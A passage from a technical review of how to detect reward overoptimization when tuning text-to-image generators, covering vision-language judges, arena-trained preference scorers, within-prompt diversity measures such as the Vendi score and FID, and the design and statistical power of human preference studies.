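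When a judge scored images one at a time, an error counted as missed if the edited image got the same score as the original. In some settings the judges missed more than half of the errors, and they did worse on images than on written answers. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation and still didn't lower the score. Judges did better when they chose between the original and the edited image, though they still made mistakes.

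This matters for designs like that of Yang and colleagues, whose judges scored images one at a time. If a judge gives an image the same score with or without an extra finger, averaging its scores over 2,048 images won't reveal the error. FOCUS probably understates how well judges would do on heavily overoptimized images, because its errors are deliberately subtle. Garish colours or a collapse into one style should be easier to detect.

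The most useful recent agreement figures come from tuned generators. Ban and colleagues collected 1,899 human votes comparing six alternatives with their best version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which they tuned on PickScore and the checklist together. The table gives that version's win rate against each alternative.

| Alternative | People | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 55.9% | 60.9% |
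| Tuned on PickScore | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| Tuned on HPSv3 | 63.0% | 77.3% |
| Fine-tuned on its own best images | 64.9% | 74.2% |
| Tuned on four scorers | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Tuned on ImageReward | 95.5% | 77.5% |

Gemini, the judge model, and the human voters picked the same winner every time, but they disagreed about how bad the losers were. Gemini rated the generators tuned on HPSv3 and on ImageReward equally poor, and in its direct comparison the HPSv3 generator lost to the untuned model two times in three. People rated the ImageReward generator far worse than the HPSv3 one, which they put only slightly behind the untuned model, by a margin that could be chance. The judge's choice of winner is therefore more trustworthy here than the size of its margin.

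### A scorer trained on arena votes

Arena's votes can also train a new preference scorer. For *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, researchers at Arena and UCLA trained one on about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. They added one linear layer to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it with the usual pairwise loss.

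The images are much newer than those used to train PickScore, and the prompts come from people using current generators. In other respects the scorer is much like the older ones, trained with the same loss to predict the same kind of holistic choice. Its voters may also share the earlier raters' preference for attractive faces. Its backbone is from the same family as HPSv3's.

The researchers used the scorer as a training reward, and the results still give evidence about its errors. When they tuned FLUX.2-dev on it alone, the reward kept rising, but with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the best checkpoint won only 50.7 percent of comparisons with the untuned model. Gemini rated the tuned images no worse on looks but worse at following the prompt, and this problem grew as training went on. Tuning on PickScore also made the images follow the prompt less well. A scorer that rates images highly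 despite missing content will do the same when it is held out, so this one can't replace a checklist, despite its 5 million votes.

Training the scorer on more votes did help when the researchers combined it with other rewards. The tuned generator's win rate was 53.7 percent with a scorer trained on 10,000 votes and 64.2 percent with one trained on the full set.

### When two judges disagree

The same paper had GPT-5.4 repeat Gemini's comparisons. These are the win rates against the untuned generators:

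| Generator and training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, arena scorer | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev, PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4, arena scorer and checklist | 40.1% | 57.9% |
| Ideogram 4, PickScore and checklist | 52.4% | 45.1% |

For FLUX.2-dev, each figure has a margin of about 2.5 points. Both Ideogram runs also included a reward for correct lettering. Gemini rated one of them worse than the untuned model and the other better, and GPT-5.4 did the opposite. Neither judge consistently favoured one training reward, so a simple adjustment couldn't correct for the difference.

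Live votes on Arena provide a rough check on the win rates estimated by Gemini and GPT-5.4. A lead of $\Delta$ points in the site's Elo ratings corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$. The final version of FLUX.2-dev, tuned on a combination of rewards, was 69 points above the untuned model, which implies a win rate of about 60 percent. The comparable estimates are 66.0 percent from Gemini and 57.2 from GPT-5.4, assuming the live version was the one tuned with the arena scorer. The tuned Ideogram 4 led by about 20 points, which implies 53 percent, against estimates of 55.3 from Gemini and 62.3 from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was therefore closer for FLUX.2-dev and Gemini for Ideogram 4. The implied rates are indirect, since voters mostly compared each version with other companies' generators.

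Gemini also wasn't fully held out. The researchers used its win rates to choose the best checkpoint from each run, and Gemini models wrote the checklist questions. GPT-5.4 wasn't used for either step, so it was a more independent judge than Gemini, but it wasn't always more accurate.

A judge's answer is easier to check when the question is narrow. After the researchers found that a tuned generator was turning requested illustrations into photographs, they showed a vision-language model the tuned and untuned images for the same prompt, in both orders, and asked which was more photorealistic. They used the answers in training, but an evaluator could keep such a question out of training and count how often the judge picks the tuned image over a few hundred prompts for illustrations. A share well above half would reveal the drift, regardless of which images the judge would rate as better overall.

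## Measuring lost diversity

Nearly all the measures so far rate images one at a time or compare them in pairs, then average the results, so they can miss a loss of diversity. Suppose a generator answers "a dog in a park" with a spaniel, a terrier, a puppy and a greyhound, in different poses and light, and each image scores 8 on the training reward. After tuning, it produces the same golden retriever at sunset for every seed, so someone who generates four images to choose one no longer has a choice. That image also scores 8, so the average training reward doesn't change. The held-out averages can stay the same too, because an average of separate scores doesn't measure how much the images resemble each other.

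### Why tuning narrows the output

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a generator is tuned on a reward alone, collapsing onto one image per prompt is optimal. If a generator makes image $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its average reward for a prompt is $\int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx$. Moving probability from a lower-scoring image to a higher-scoring one always raises that average, so a generator maximizes it by always making the highest-scoring image. If several images tie for the highest score, any mixture of them gives the same average, so making more than one of them doesn't increase the reward.

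From this they conclude that reward hacking comes from the objective and not from faulty scorers. That is right about collapse, but other exploits, such as adding garbled text, depend on a scorer that overrates them. The proof also describes the optimum for an unrestricted generator, which a real tuning run may never reach. Still, even a perfect scorer of single images would push a generator towards collapse if used as the training reward, and wouldn't detect the collapse if held out for evaluation.

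As in the model of shared errors, a KL penalty changes the optimal generator to one that weights each of the base model's images by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the image's reward.

If the base model makes two images equally often and their rewards differ by 0.5, the tuned generator makes the better one 1.6 times as often as the other when $\beta=1$. When $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is about 148, so most users would never see the other image.

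### Distances and effective counts

The simplest measure of within-prompt diversity is the mean distance between pairs of images. For $n$ images from the prompt $c$,

$$D(c)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j).$$

Evaluators use several distances $d$. LPIPS compares two images' activations at several layers of an image network, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. It responds strongly to layout and texture, so moving the dog to the other side of the picture can count as a large change. Alternatively, evaluators can convert each image into a feature vector $\phi(x)$ and use $1-\cos(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j))$. CLIP's vectors mostly reflect what a caption would mention. DINO is a family of networks trained on images without captions, and its vectors also capture differences that a caption would leave out. Another advantage of DINO is that none of the usual preference scorers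 use it as a backbone.

A mean distance can't distinguish a few tight clusters from an even spread. The Vendi score can, because it estimates how many different images there are. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between the $n$ images, with 1 for identical images, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. Then

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

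where zero eigenvalues contribute nothing. Four completely different images give four eigenvalues of 1/4 and a score of 4. Two identical pairs give two eigenvalues of 1/2 and a score of 2, and four copies give a single eigenvalue of 1 and a score of 1.

| Four images | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All completely different | 1 | 4 |
| Two identical pairs, completely different from each other | 0.67 | 2 |
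| Four copies | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs, 0.9 apart | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| Every image 0.6 from every other | 0.60 | 3.3 |

The last two rows have the same mean distance, but a user would see two pictures in one case and four in the other. The Vendi score can't exceed the number of images, so the evaluator should use the same number of images from both generators.

### Comparing with a reference set

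Other measures ask how well the generator covers a set of reference images, which may be photographs or the base model's own output. Recall draws a sphere around each generated image $x$, reaching to its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour at distance $\rho_k(x)$. It is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one sphere:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{y\in R}\mathbf 1\big[\,\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|\le\rho_k(x)\ \text{for some generated }x\,\big].$$

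Jena and colleagues use the base model's images as the reference set $R$, with $k=10$. If the tuned generator makes only one kind of picture, the spheres are small and close together, so most of the base model's images fall outside them.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) treats each set of images as a Gaussian cloud in the feature space of Inception, an older image classifier, and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two clouds:

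$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, FID reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. Suppose the base model's images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A tuned generator with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1 has changed its style but kept all its variety, and its FID is 0.64. A tuned generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 has the same FID, even though it has lost most of its variety.

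To separate the two, Jena and colleagues propose a spectral distance that compares only the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices, $\sum_i(\lambda_1^{(i)}-\lambda_2^{(i)})^2$. This distance is 0 for the first generator and 0.92 for the second. It doesn't give the direction of a change, so a generator that became more varied would also get a distance above zero. They also propose a version that uses the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Their test has at most 2,000 images per generator, fewer than Inception's 2,048 features, so some eigenvalues are zero and the logarithmic version depends on how the evaluator replaces them.

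### How pooling can hide a collapse

All these measures can miss a collapse if the evaluator pools images from different prompts. For example, an evaluator might generate 10 images for each of 100 prompts. The base model's images are 0.3 apart on average within a prompt and 0.8 apart between prompts. For each prompt, a tuned generator produces the same one of the base model's images for every seed. The average distance within a prompt falls to 0, but the pooled average stays close to 0.8 because about 99% of the pairs come from different prompts.

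| | Mean distance within prompts | Mean distance over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.795 |
| Tuned generator | 0 | 0.793 |

The pooled figure barely changes because only 0.9 percent of the pairs come from the same prompt. A pooled FID would barely change either, because over many prompts the repeated pictures are still a fair sample of the base model's output, so the mean and covariance stay about the same. The usual FID calculation draws only one image for each of many captions, so it can't detect the repetition at all.

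An evaluator should therefore calculate diversity for each prompt and compare it with the base model's diversity on the same prompt, as with the held-out scores. Eight images per prompt give 28 pairs. The result can go on the same plot as the held-out scores.

### The trade-off with reward

Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL with DRaFT, separately on PickScore and HPSv2. To measure coverage, they generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and compared them with the base model's images from the same seeds. They tried three ways of limiting the loss of diversity:

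- adding a KL penalty during training;
- scaling down the weight changes after training;
- annealed importance guidance (AIG), their own method.

AIG mixes the predictions of the two models at each denoising step. The base model dominates early, when the composition takes shape, and the tuned model dominates later, when the details are filled in. In the runs tuned on PickScore, AIG gave the best trade-off between reward and diversity, and scaling the weights mostly beat the KL penalty. In the runs tuned on HPSv2, AIG's lead was smaller and the KL penalty beat scaling the weights. The best penalty weight also depended on the generator. With PickScore, SDXL made good images at a penalty weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. A penalty weight that preserved diversity in one study is a poor guide to the right weight for another.

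In the user study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes. They saw nine randomly chosen images from each method for the same prompt, so they could judge variety directly. They preferred AIG to plain DRaFT on both diversity and quality, and AIG's images matched the prompt about as well. Giving every participant equal weight changed the results little. The preference on quality is a sign of overoptimization, because plain DRaFT had the highest training reward but people thought its images were worse. Participants didn't compare either method with the base model, so the study doesn't show how much of the base model's variety was left.

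AIG assumes, as Jena and colleagues state, that each kind of image the base model makes has a high-reward version close to it. That usually holds when the reward mostly changes style. But if the prompt asks for two dogs and the base model has already placed three in the composition, changing details later can't fix the error.

Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, switch models abruptly, using the base model for the first part of the generation and the tuned one for the rest. They also train the tuned model for its limited role, by adding noise to real photographs and rewarding it for what it makes of them. Their main diversity measure is the mean DINO distance among five images for each of 400 prompts. These are the results for SDXL tuned on HPSv2.1, with FID measured against COCO photographs:

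| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
| ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 23.00 | 1.295 | 0.233 | 42.2 |
| ReFL after a base-model start | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
| ImageReFL | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 0.212 | 31.7 |

ImageReFL has a lower training reward than plain ReFL, but 38 percent more diversity and higher scores on both held-out scorers. Some of ReFL's extra training reward therefore probably didn't reflect better images. The table has no row for the untuned model, so it doesn't show how much diversity each method lost. However, Sorokin and colleagues plot a clear decline in DINO distance as ReFL tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5.

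The two middle rows have almost the same DINO distance, but their FIDs differ by 13 points. Something other than variety within prompts caused that difference.

Twenty people then compared rows of images from ReFL and ImageReFL, casting 4,800 votes in all. The table gives ImageReFL's win rate on each question.

| Generator and training reward | More diverse | Better match to the prompt | More attractive |
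|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 74.0% | 51.8% | 45.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 74.1% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.3% |
| SDXL, PickScore | 77.3% | 60.8% | 68.8% |

In all four cases, the generator that people judged more diverse also had the larger DINO distance. The size of the gap in distance matched the size of the majority less well. SDXL tuned on HPSv2.1 had the second-largest gap, 0.058, but the smallest majority. The distance is therefore good evidence that diversity differs, but it doesn't measure how much people will notice.

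### When every score rises and diversity falls

GARDO, the method from He and colleagues whose held-out scores appeared earlier, encourages diversity by giving more weight to good images that are unusual. When an image earns an above-average reward, GARDO multiplies its advantage by the DINOv3 distance to the most similar image in its group. The diversity measure is the mean DINOv3 distance among images of the same prompt, apparently multiplied by 100. All these generators started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained on GenEval.

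| Generator | GenEval (training reward) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty and altered reward scaling | 0.81 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 |
| DiffusionNFT, no KL penalty | 0.94 | 11.78 |
| DiffusionNFT with GARDO | 0.95 | 14.57 |

The generator in the last row scored higher than the base model on HPSv3 (12.17, up from 9.70), PickScore, ImageReward, CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor. It looks better in every respect by the cross-reward test, but its diversity had fallen by a third. This is the clearest published example of a loss that doesn't show up in held-out scores.

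The figure of 24.95, which is above the base model's, needs more caution because it isn't a held-out measure. GARDO trains on DINOv3 distances, and He and colleagues also use them to measure diversity. The generator may have learned changes that move an image far in DINOv3's feature space but that people hardly notice. Repeating the measurement with LPIPS or CLIP features would test this, as would a user study, which the paper doesn't have.

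### FID against human rankings

FID can disagree strongly with people's preferences. Kirstain and colleagues generated images for 100 COCO captions with nine models and asked people to rank the images. The models' win rates in the human rankings correlated at 0.917 with their win rates under PickScore and at −0.900 with those under FID. A measure unrelated to preference would give a correlation near zero, so FID's strong negative correlation needs an explanation.

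The nine models were three generators, each at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9. Kirstain and colleagues suggest that a higher scale makes images more vivid, which people tend to like, but less similar to COCO's photographs, which worsens FID. If so, the −0.900 correlation comes mostly from the guidance scale and might not recur with nine unrelated generators.

Xu and colleagues compared six separately developed generators and found a rank correlation of 0.09 between human rankings and FID rankings. Openjourney ranked first with people and fifth on FID. But with six generators, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.45 when there is no true relationship, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate one. The two rankings were also based on different images. People ranked each generator's best of ten images for prompts from real users, while FID was calculated on images generated from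 COCO captions.

Both studies show that FID is not a substitute for human preference. They don't show that it measures diversity badly, because people ranked single images and so couldn't reward variety. Photographs are also a poor reference for a generator tuned away from a photographic look. Using the base model's images as the reference removes that problem, but the score still mixes a change of style with a loss of variety.

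### Variety that was only failure

Diversity can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes, which isn't a loss. If someone asks for a green rabbit, a weak base model may draw two green rabbits, a brown one, a rabbit beside a green ball and something that isn't a rabbit. Much of the variety in these images comes from mistakes. Such mistakes can be common. In the TIA2 benchmark, raters accepted only 42 percent of the images from an untuned Stable Diffusion 2.1.

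To separate the two, the evaluator can measure diversity among acceptable images only:

$$D_{\text{acc}}(c)=\text{mean of }d(x_i,x_j)\text{ over pairs in which both images are acceptable}.$$

In this invented example, the base model makes ten images for a prompt and four are acceptable. Acceptable images are 0.3 apart, failed images are 0.6 apart, and an acceptable image is 0.5 from a failed one.

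| Generator | Acceptable images | Distance, all images | Distance, acceptable only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 of 10 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Tuned, version A | 10 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Tuned, version B | 10 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Version A appears to have lost 41 percent of its diversity, but only because it stopped making mistakes. Version B has lost two-thirds of the variety that a user could have wanted.

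The result depends on how images are judged acceptable. The check, whether done by a person or with a checklist, should cover only what the prompt specifies. A preference scorer that scores photographs higher would filter out paintings, removing legitimate variety before it is measured. The evaluator has to exclude prompts for which either generator produced fewer than two acceptable images, and should report how many were excluded because they are usually the hard ones.

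Published studies of reward tuning rarely separate the two kinds of variety, but He and colleagues' results allow a rough check. The base model scored only 0.63 on GenEval, so some of the fall in diversity from 21.84 to 15.60 under plain GRPO could have come from fixing mistakes. But GARDO without its diversity term reached the same 0.95 on GenEval as GRPO and kept a diversity score of 19.98. This version doesn't train on DINOv3 distances, so the comparison is fair. About 70 percent of GRPO's diversity loss was therefore unnecessary for reaching that reward. The check is rough because the diversity scores come from DrawBench prompts rather than GenEval's.

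An average distance can also stay high when one kind of variety disappears. A generator tuned on HPSv2 might draw every doctor as White but still vary the poses, rooms and lighting enough to keep its average DINO distance high. If a particular kind of variety matters, the evaluator has to count it directly.

### Asking people to judge sets

Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, collected 13,500 human judgements of sets of images. Raters saw two grids of eight images for the same prompt and imagined that two designers had sketched them for a presentation. They rated on a five-point scale which designer's sketches they would rather show to their colleagues. The study compared three generators in pairs (B, a smaller version of it called B′, and a separate system, A), using 500 prompts from each of three sources and three raters for each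 comparison. Agreement among raters was moderate for COCO captions (a kappa of 0.57) and lower for prompts from real users (0.33).

Arabzadeh and colleagues then tested which automatic measures predicted the choices. One was a plain diversity measure, the mean similarity of the images in a grid. Another starts from each image's relevance $f(x_i)$, its similarity to a picture known to suit the prompt, and reduces it if the viewer has already seen something similar:

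$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}\gamma^{\,i-1}f(x_i)\Big(1-\max_{j<i}\mathrm{sim}(x_i,x_j)\Big).$$

Here $\gamma=0.9$ is the chance that the viewer continues to the next image, and the first image counts in full. If the grid contains one picture eight times, only the first copy counts. The table shows how often each measure matched human judgments about A and B′ on prompts where all three raters agreed.

| Measure | COCO captions | Long descriptions | Users' prompts |
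|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diversity | 41.9% | 42.1% | 46.3% |
| Relevance | 55.3% | 64.1% | 60.2% |
| Relevance, reduced for repetition | 61.2% | 58.8% | 60.7% |

Plain diversity did not agree with people's choices to a statistically significant degree in any comparison. Reducing relevance for repetition improved agreement on captions, worsened it on long descriptions and barely changed it on users' prompts. In a second version, which assumes that people may stop looking once an image satisfies them, the reduction improved agreement on all three sources, by 0.7 to 5 points. People apparently wanted relevant images first and variety among them second, which supports measuring diversity only among acceptable images.

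The study also tested FID by comparing the grids that people preferred with those they rejected. On the long descriptions, the rejected grids had better FID scores in two of the three comparisons. The third result is doubtful because its two FID values are the same as those printed for a different comparison on COCO captions.

These were three ordinary generators rather than one generator before and after tuning, so they may have differed little in variety. To find out whether people see a suspected collapse, evaluators should show them sets of images and ask about diversity as a separate question. In one of Sorokin and colleagues' four comparisons, raters found ImageReFL's rows more diverse but not more attractive, so asking only which row looked better would not have revealed the difference.

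## Designing the human study

Human raters can check whether a tuned generator's higher scores come with better images, but a badly designed study can miss overoptimization, just as a held-out scorer can. The evaluator has to choose which checkpoints raters compare, what to ask them, how to display the images and how many votes to collect.

### Which checkpoints to compare

As with held-out scores, comparing only the final checkpoint with the base model can hide harm from the last part of training. For example, raters might prefer the final checkpoint to the base model 55 percent of the time, but prefer an earlier checkpoint to the base model 60 percent of the time. To detect this, the study needs images from the base model, the checkpoint with the highest held-out score, and the final checkpoint. Comparing the last two is the most direct test of overoptimization, because it shows whether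 people like the images less after the extra training.

The highest held-out score is partly luck, since the evaluator is picking the best of several noisy averages, so it is better to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and collect votes on another. If the held-out score never falls, there is no peak to choose, and the evaluator can instead use the checkpoint whose gain in training reward is closest to half the final gain. The human votes could still show a decline that the held-out scorers missed, perhaps because they share the training reward's errors.

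### Paired choices or separate ratings

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) recommend having people rate each image separately on a five-point scale. They object to paired choices mainly because the result depends on the baseline, which soon goes out of date, and because a win doesn't show whether the winning image is good or the other one is bad. They accept that pairs are easier to judge and tend to give more consistent answers.

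The first objection matters less here, because the base model is the natural baseline for a test of overoptimization. The second still applies, because the win rate counts every vote equally. A tuned generator might win 55 percent of pairs by small margins because its colours are richer, and lose the other 45 percent badly because the hands are deformed. Paired choices remain the better main measure, but raters should also mark serious defects in each image separately.

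The wording of a rating scale has a large effect on how much raters agree. In a pilot with 100 generated images and 100 photographs, Otani and colleagues compared the usual general labels with labels that specified whether an image looked real or AI-generated and how much of the caption it matched. With the specific labels, Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for prompt match. However, the realism labels would be wrong for a prompt that requests an oil painting.

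### One question or several

An overall question comes closest to what users care about, but it lets a gain in one quality cancel a loss in another. A single narrow question can be worse because it can miss the loss entirely. Otani and colleagues compared LAFITE, an older generator trained with a CLIP-based loss, with three others. LAFITE had the highest CLIPScore of the four, higher than real photographs. Human raters placed it second for prompt match but last for realism, at 1.77 out of 5. If they had judged only prompt match, LAFITE would have looked like one of the better generators. The CLIP loss may not be the cause of its poor realism, since LAFITE is also a different kind of network from the others.

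It is reasonable to ask raters which image they prefer overall, which matches the prompt better, which has better visual quality, and whether either has a serious defect, such as a malformed hand or garbled lettering. The overall question should come first, because searching for defects probably changes how people see the whole image. Careful wording can't remove every bias. In Mannering and colleagues' study, people asked to judge fidelity still ranked attractive faces higher.

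The evaluator also has to decide whether to allow ties. If raters must choose, they will split roughly evenly on pairs they can't tell apart, which pulls the win rate towards 50 percent. Suppose that with ties allowed, the tuned image wins 30 of 100 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 50. Counting each tie as half a win gives 55 percent, while dropping the ties gives 60 percent. Both are legitimate, but only the three separate counts show how many comparisons were tied. Offering two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad", also helps, because it separates pairs of excellent images from pairs of ruined ones. Hurried raters can use ties to avoid choosing, so the evaluator should check whether a few people account for most of them.

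### Viewing time, size and order

People who vote quickly probably favour images with strong colour and contrast, which they notice at a glance, while a broken hand takes a closer look to find. If so, quick votes would favour the kind of change that tuning on HPSv2 tends to produce and miss some of the damage. An experiment by Otani and colleagues indirectly supports this. They collected the same kind of ratings from four groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and set different entry requirements for each group.

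| Requirement | Median time per task | Agreement on realism | Realism, generated images | Realism, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience on the site | 12 s | 0.11 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experience, and living in an English-speaking country | 16 s | 0.39 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Both of these and a skills test | 20 s | 0.37 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| The site's "Master" status | 25 s | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

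The fastest group saw a gap of 0.97 points between photographs and images from Stable Diffusion, about half the slowest group's 1.93. The groups differed in more than speed, so the extra time may not explain the larger gap. But careless raters make flawed images look better than they are, and a study that relied on them could miss overoptimization.

An evaluator can test the effect of viewing time by randomly assigning raters to two conditions. One group sees each pair of images for three seconds, and the other can zoom in and take as long as it likes. If the tuned generator would win 58 percent of the quick votes and 50 percent of the careful ones, about 600 votes in each condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Which condition is more relevant depends on how the images will be used, since people usually glance at a picture when scrolling but look more carefully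 before printing one.

Shrinking images can hide the same defects. A hand that is 50 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel image is only about 12 pixels wide at 256. Otani and colleagues found that one paper had shown every image at 256 by 256 pixels, while others had shown images from different generators at different resolutions. Both images in a pair should appear at the same size, preferably at full resolution.

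Raters shouldn't know which generator made which image, and the software should randomize which image appears on the left. If people choose the left image 53 percent of the time when they can't tell two images apart, always putting the tuned image there could raise its win rate by up to three points. Mixing the pairs from all three checkpoint comparisons in random order keeps fatigue from affecting one comparison more than the others.

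### Recruiting raters and drawing prompts

Raters should have no stake in the result, and there should be enough of them that no individual's taste dominates. In their main study on COCO captions, Otani and colleagues collected 15,000 ratings from 148 people in 30 hours, with a limit of 250 per person. At five cents each, the ratings cost $750 before any platform fees. Several of the workers' submissions appeared to come from automation tools, so paying for completed tasks doesn't guarantee that anyone looked at the images.

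Attention checks can catch this. A few pairs can include an image made for an unrelated prompt, which an attentive rater would reject on prompt match. Repeating some pairs with the sides swapped shows whether a rater answers consistently. Otani and colleagues also suggest removing raters after the study if their answers agree poorly with the rest. That is riskier because it can remove careful raters with unusual tastes and make the remaining group look more unanimous than the public is.

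The prompts should be a random sample of what users ask for, and none should have been used for training or for choosing settings. Fixing the seeds, as in the automatic test, also stops anyone from picking the best of several images for each prompt, which would hide failures that users see regularly. A random sample may include too few prompts to test for a rare failure. If one prompt in ten calls for visible hands, a sample of 300 contains only about 30. The evaluator can add more of these prompts if they report them separately or give them less weight in the overall win rate.

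To estimate how many prompts a study needs, Otani and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their 1,000 captions and checked whether the ranking of the four generators changed. They conclude in one place that a stable ranking takes more than 500 samples, and in another that it takes more than 100 prompts. Even the larger number may be too small for comparing a base model with its tuned version, because their average realism ratings may be closer than those of the four generators, which were at least 0.37 points apart.

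### How many votes

A more precise answer comes from deciding how small a preference the study should be able to detect. Suppose the true win rate is $p$, the evaluator tests it against 50 percent at the usual 5 percent level, and the study should have an 80 percent chance of finding the difference. The number of independent votes needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

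The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.842 from the 80 percent chance of detection.

| True win rate | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 53% | about 2,180 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. Allowing ties can reduce that number. In the example with 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties, the tuned generator wins 60 percent of the votes that aren't ties, so the study needs 194 such votes, or about 388 in all. If raters had to choose and the ties split evenly, the tuned generator would win 55 percent of the votes, and the study would need 783.

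Votes on the same pair aren't independent, because when one image is clearly better, most raters will choose it. If each pair gets $m$ votes and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the total number of votes has to grow by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$, the same as for correlated scorers. With five votes per pair and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the required total rises from 783 votes to about 1,723, spread over 345 pairs.

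| Votes per pair | Total votes | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 783 | 783 |
| 3 | 1,253 | 418 |
| 5 | 1,723 | 345 |
| 10 | 2,898 | 290 |

Even with unlimited votes per pair, the study would need at least about 235 pairs. Since generating images is usually cheaper than paying raters, the most efficient way to estimate a win rate is to collect one vote on each of many pairs. The evaluator still needs several votes on some pairs to measure how much raters disagree.

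Votes from the same person are also correlated. Someone who loves vivid colour may choose the tuned generator again and again. If each person casts $k$ votes and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho_r$, the factor becomes

$$1+(m-1)\rho+(k-1)\rho_r.$$

Even a small $\rho_r$ matters when a few raters cast all the votes. With five votes per pair and an assumed $\rho_r=0.02$, a study with 100 raters needs about 2,020 votes to detect a 55 percent win rate among people in general. With 20 raters it needs about 7,900, and with 15 no number of votes is enough.

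The choice of comparison also affects how many votes the study needs. If one checkpoint beats the base model 60 percent of the time and another beats it 55 percent of the time, the standard preference formula predicts that the first will beat the second about 55 percent of the time. Testing this directly takes about 783 independent votes. Testing it indirectly, by comparing the two win rates against the base model, takes about 1,530 votes for each checkpoint. An evaluator who can run only one well-powered comparison should usually compare the peak checkpoint with the final one.

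Four questions about three pairs of checkpoints make 12 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46 percent. The evaluator should therefore state in advance which comparison and question will decide the outcome. A result that isn't significant is just as easy to misread. With 194 votes, a win rate of 52 percent has a margin of error of seven points either way, so people could prefer either checkpoint by a noticeable amount.

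### Two published studies

In *ROCM*, Shekhar and Zhang (2025) tuned consistency models, which make an image in only a few steps, separately on four scorers. Ten participants judged 300 pairs of images, each with one image from the best of these models and one from a model tuned with RLCM, an earlier reinforcement-learning method. The prompts were a random sample from two existing collections. Participants clearly preferred the new models overall and on visual appeal, but by a smaller margin on prompt match. When the training reward was an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt, the two methods were nearly level on prompt match, which a question about overall preference alone wouldn't have shown.

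With one vote per pair, 300 pairs give a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Shekhar and Zhang don't report how many votes each pair received, or whether the 300 pairs were divided among the four training rewards. If the pairs were divided evenly, with one vote each, each reward's result rests on 75 votes and has a margin of 11 points. If every participant judged all 300 pairs, there were 3,000 votes, but under the correlations assumed above, these would be equivalent to only about 310 independent votes, so the margin would still be close to six points.

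This study doesn't test for overoptimization, because it includes neither the base models nor any checkpoint from past the peak. Another graph in the paper appears to test for it. Shekhar and Zhang weakened the KL penalty step by step and plotted the reward model's predicted preference alongside what they call "actual human preference". The second curve peaks at a penalty weight of 0.0001 and then falls, while the predicted preference keeps rising. But they describe no raters, questions or vote counts for this graph, and their account of the user study covers only the best models. The second curve could be based on people or on an automatic measure, so the graph illustrates overoptimization but can't count as human evidence for it until the curve's source is clear.

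Han and colleagues ran a much smaller study in 2026 to test ThermoDPO, their method for limiting manifold drift. One annotator, a co-author, compared images for the first 30 prompts of the test set. The researchers sensibly allowed ties, asked separate questions about text accuracy and visual quality, and published the exact wording. The annotator generally preferred ThermoDPO's images on quality and found them competitive on text.

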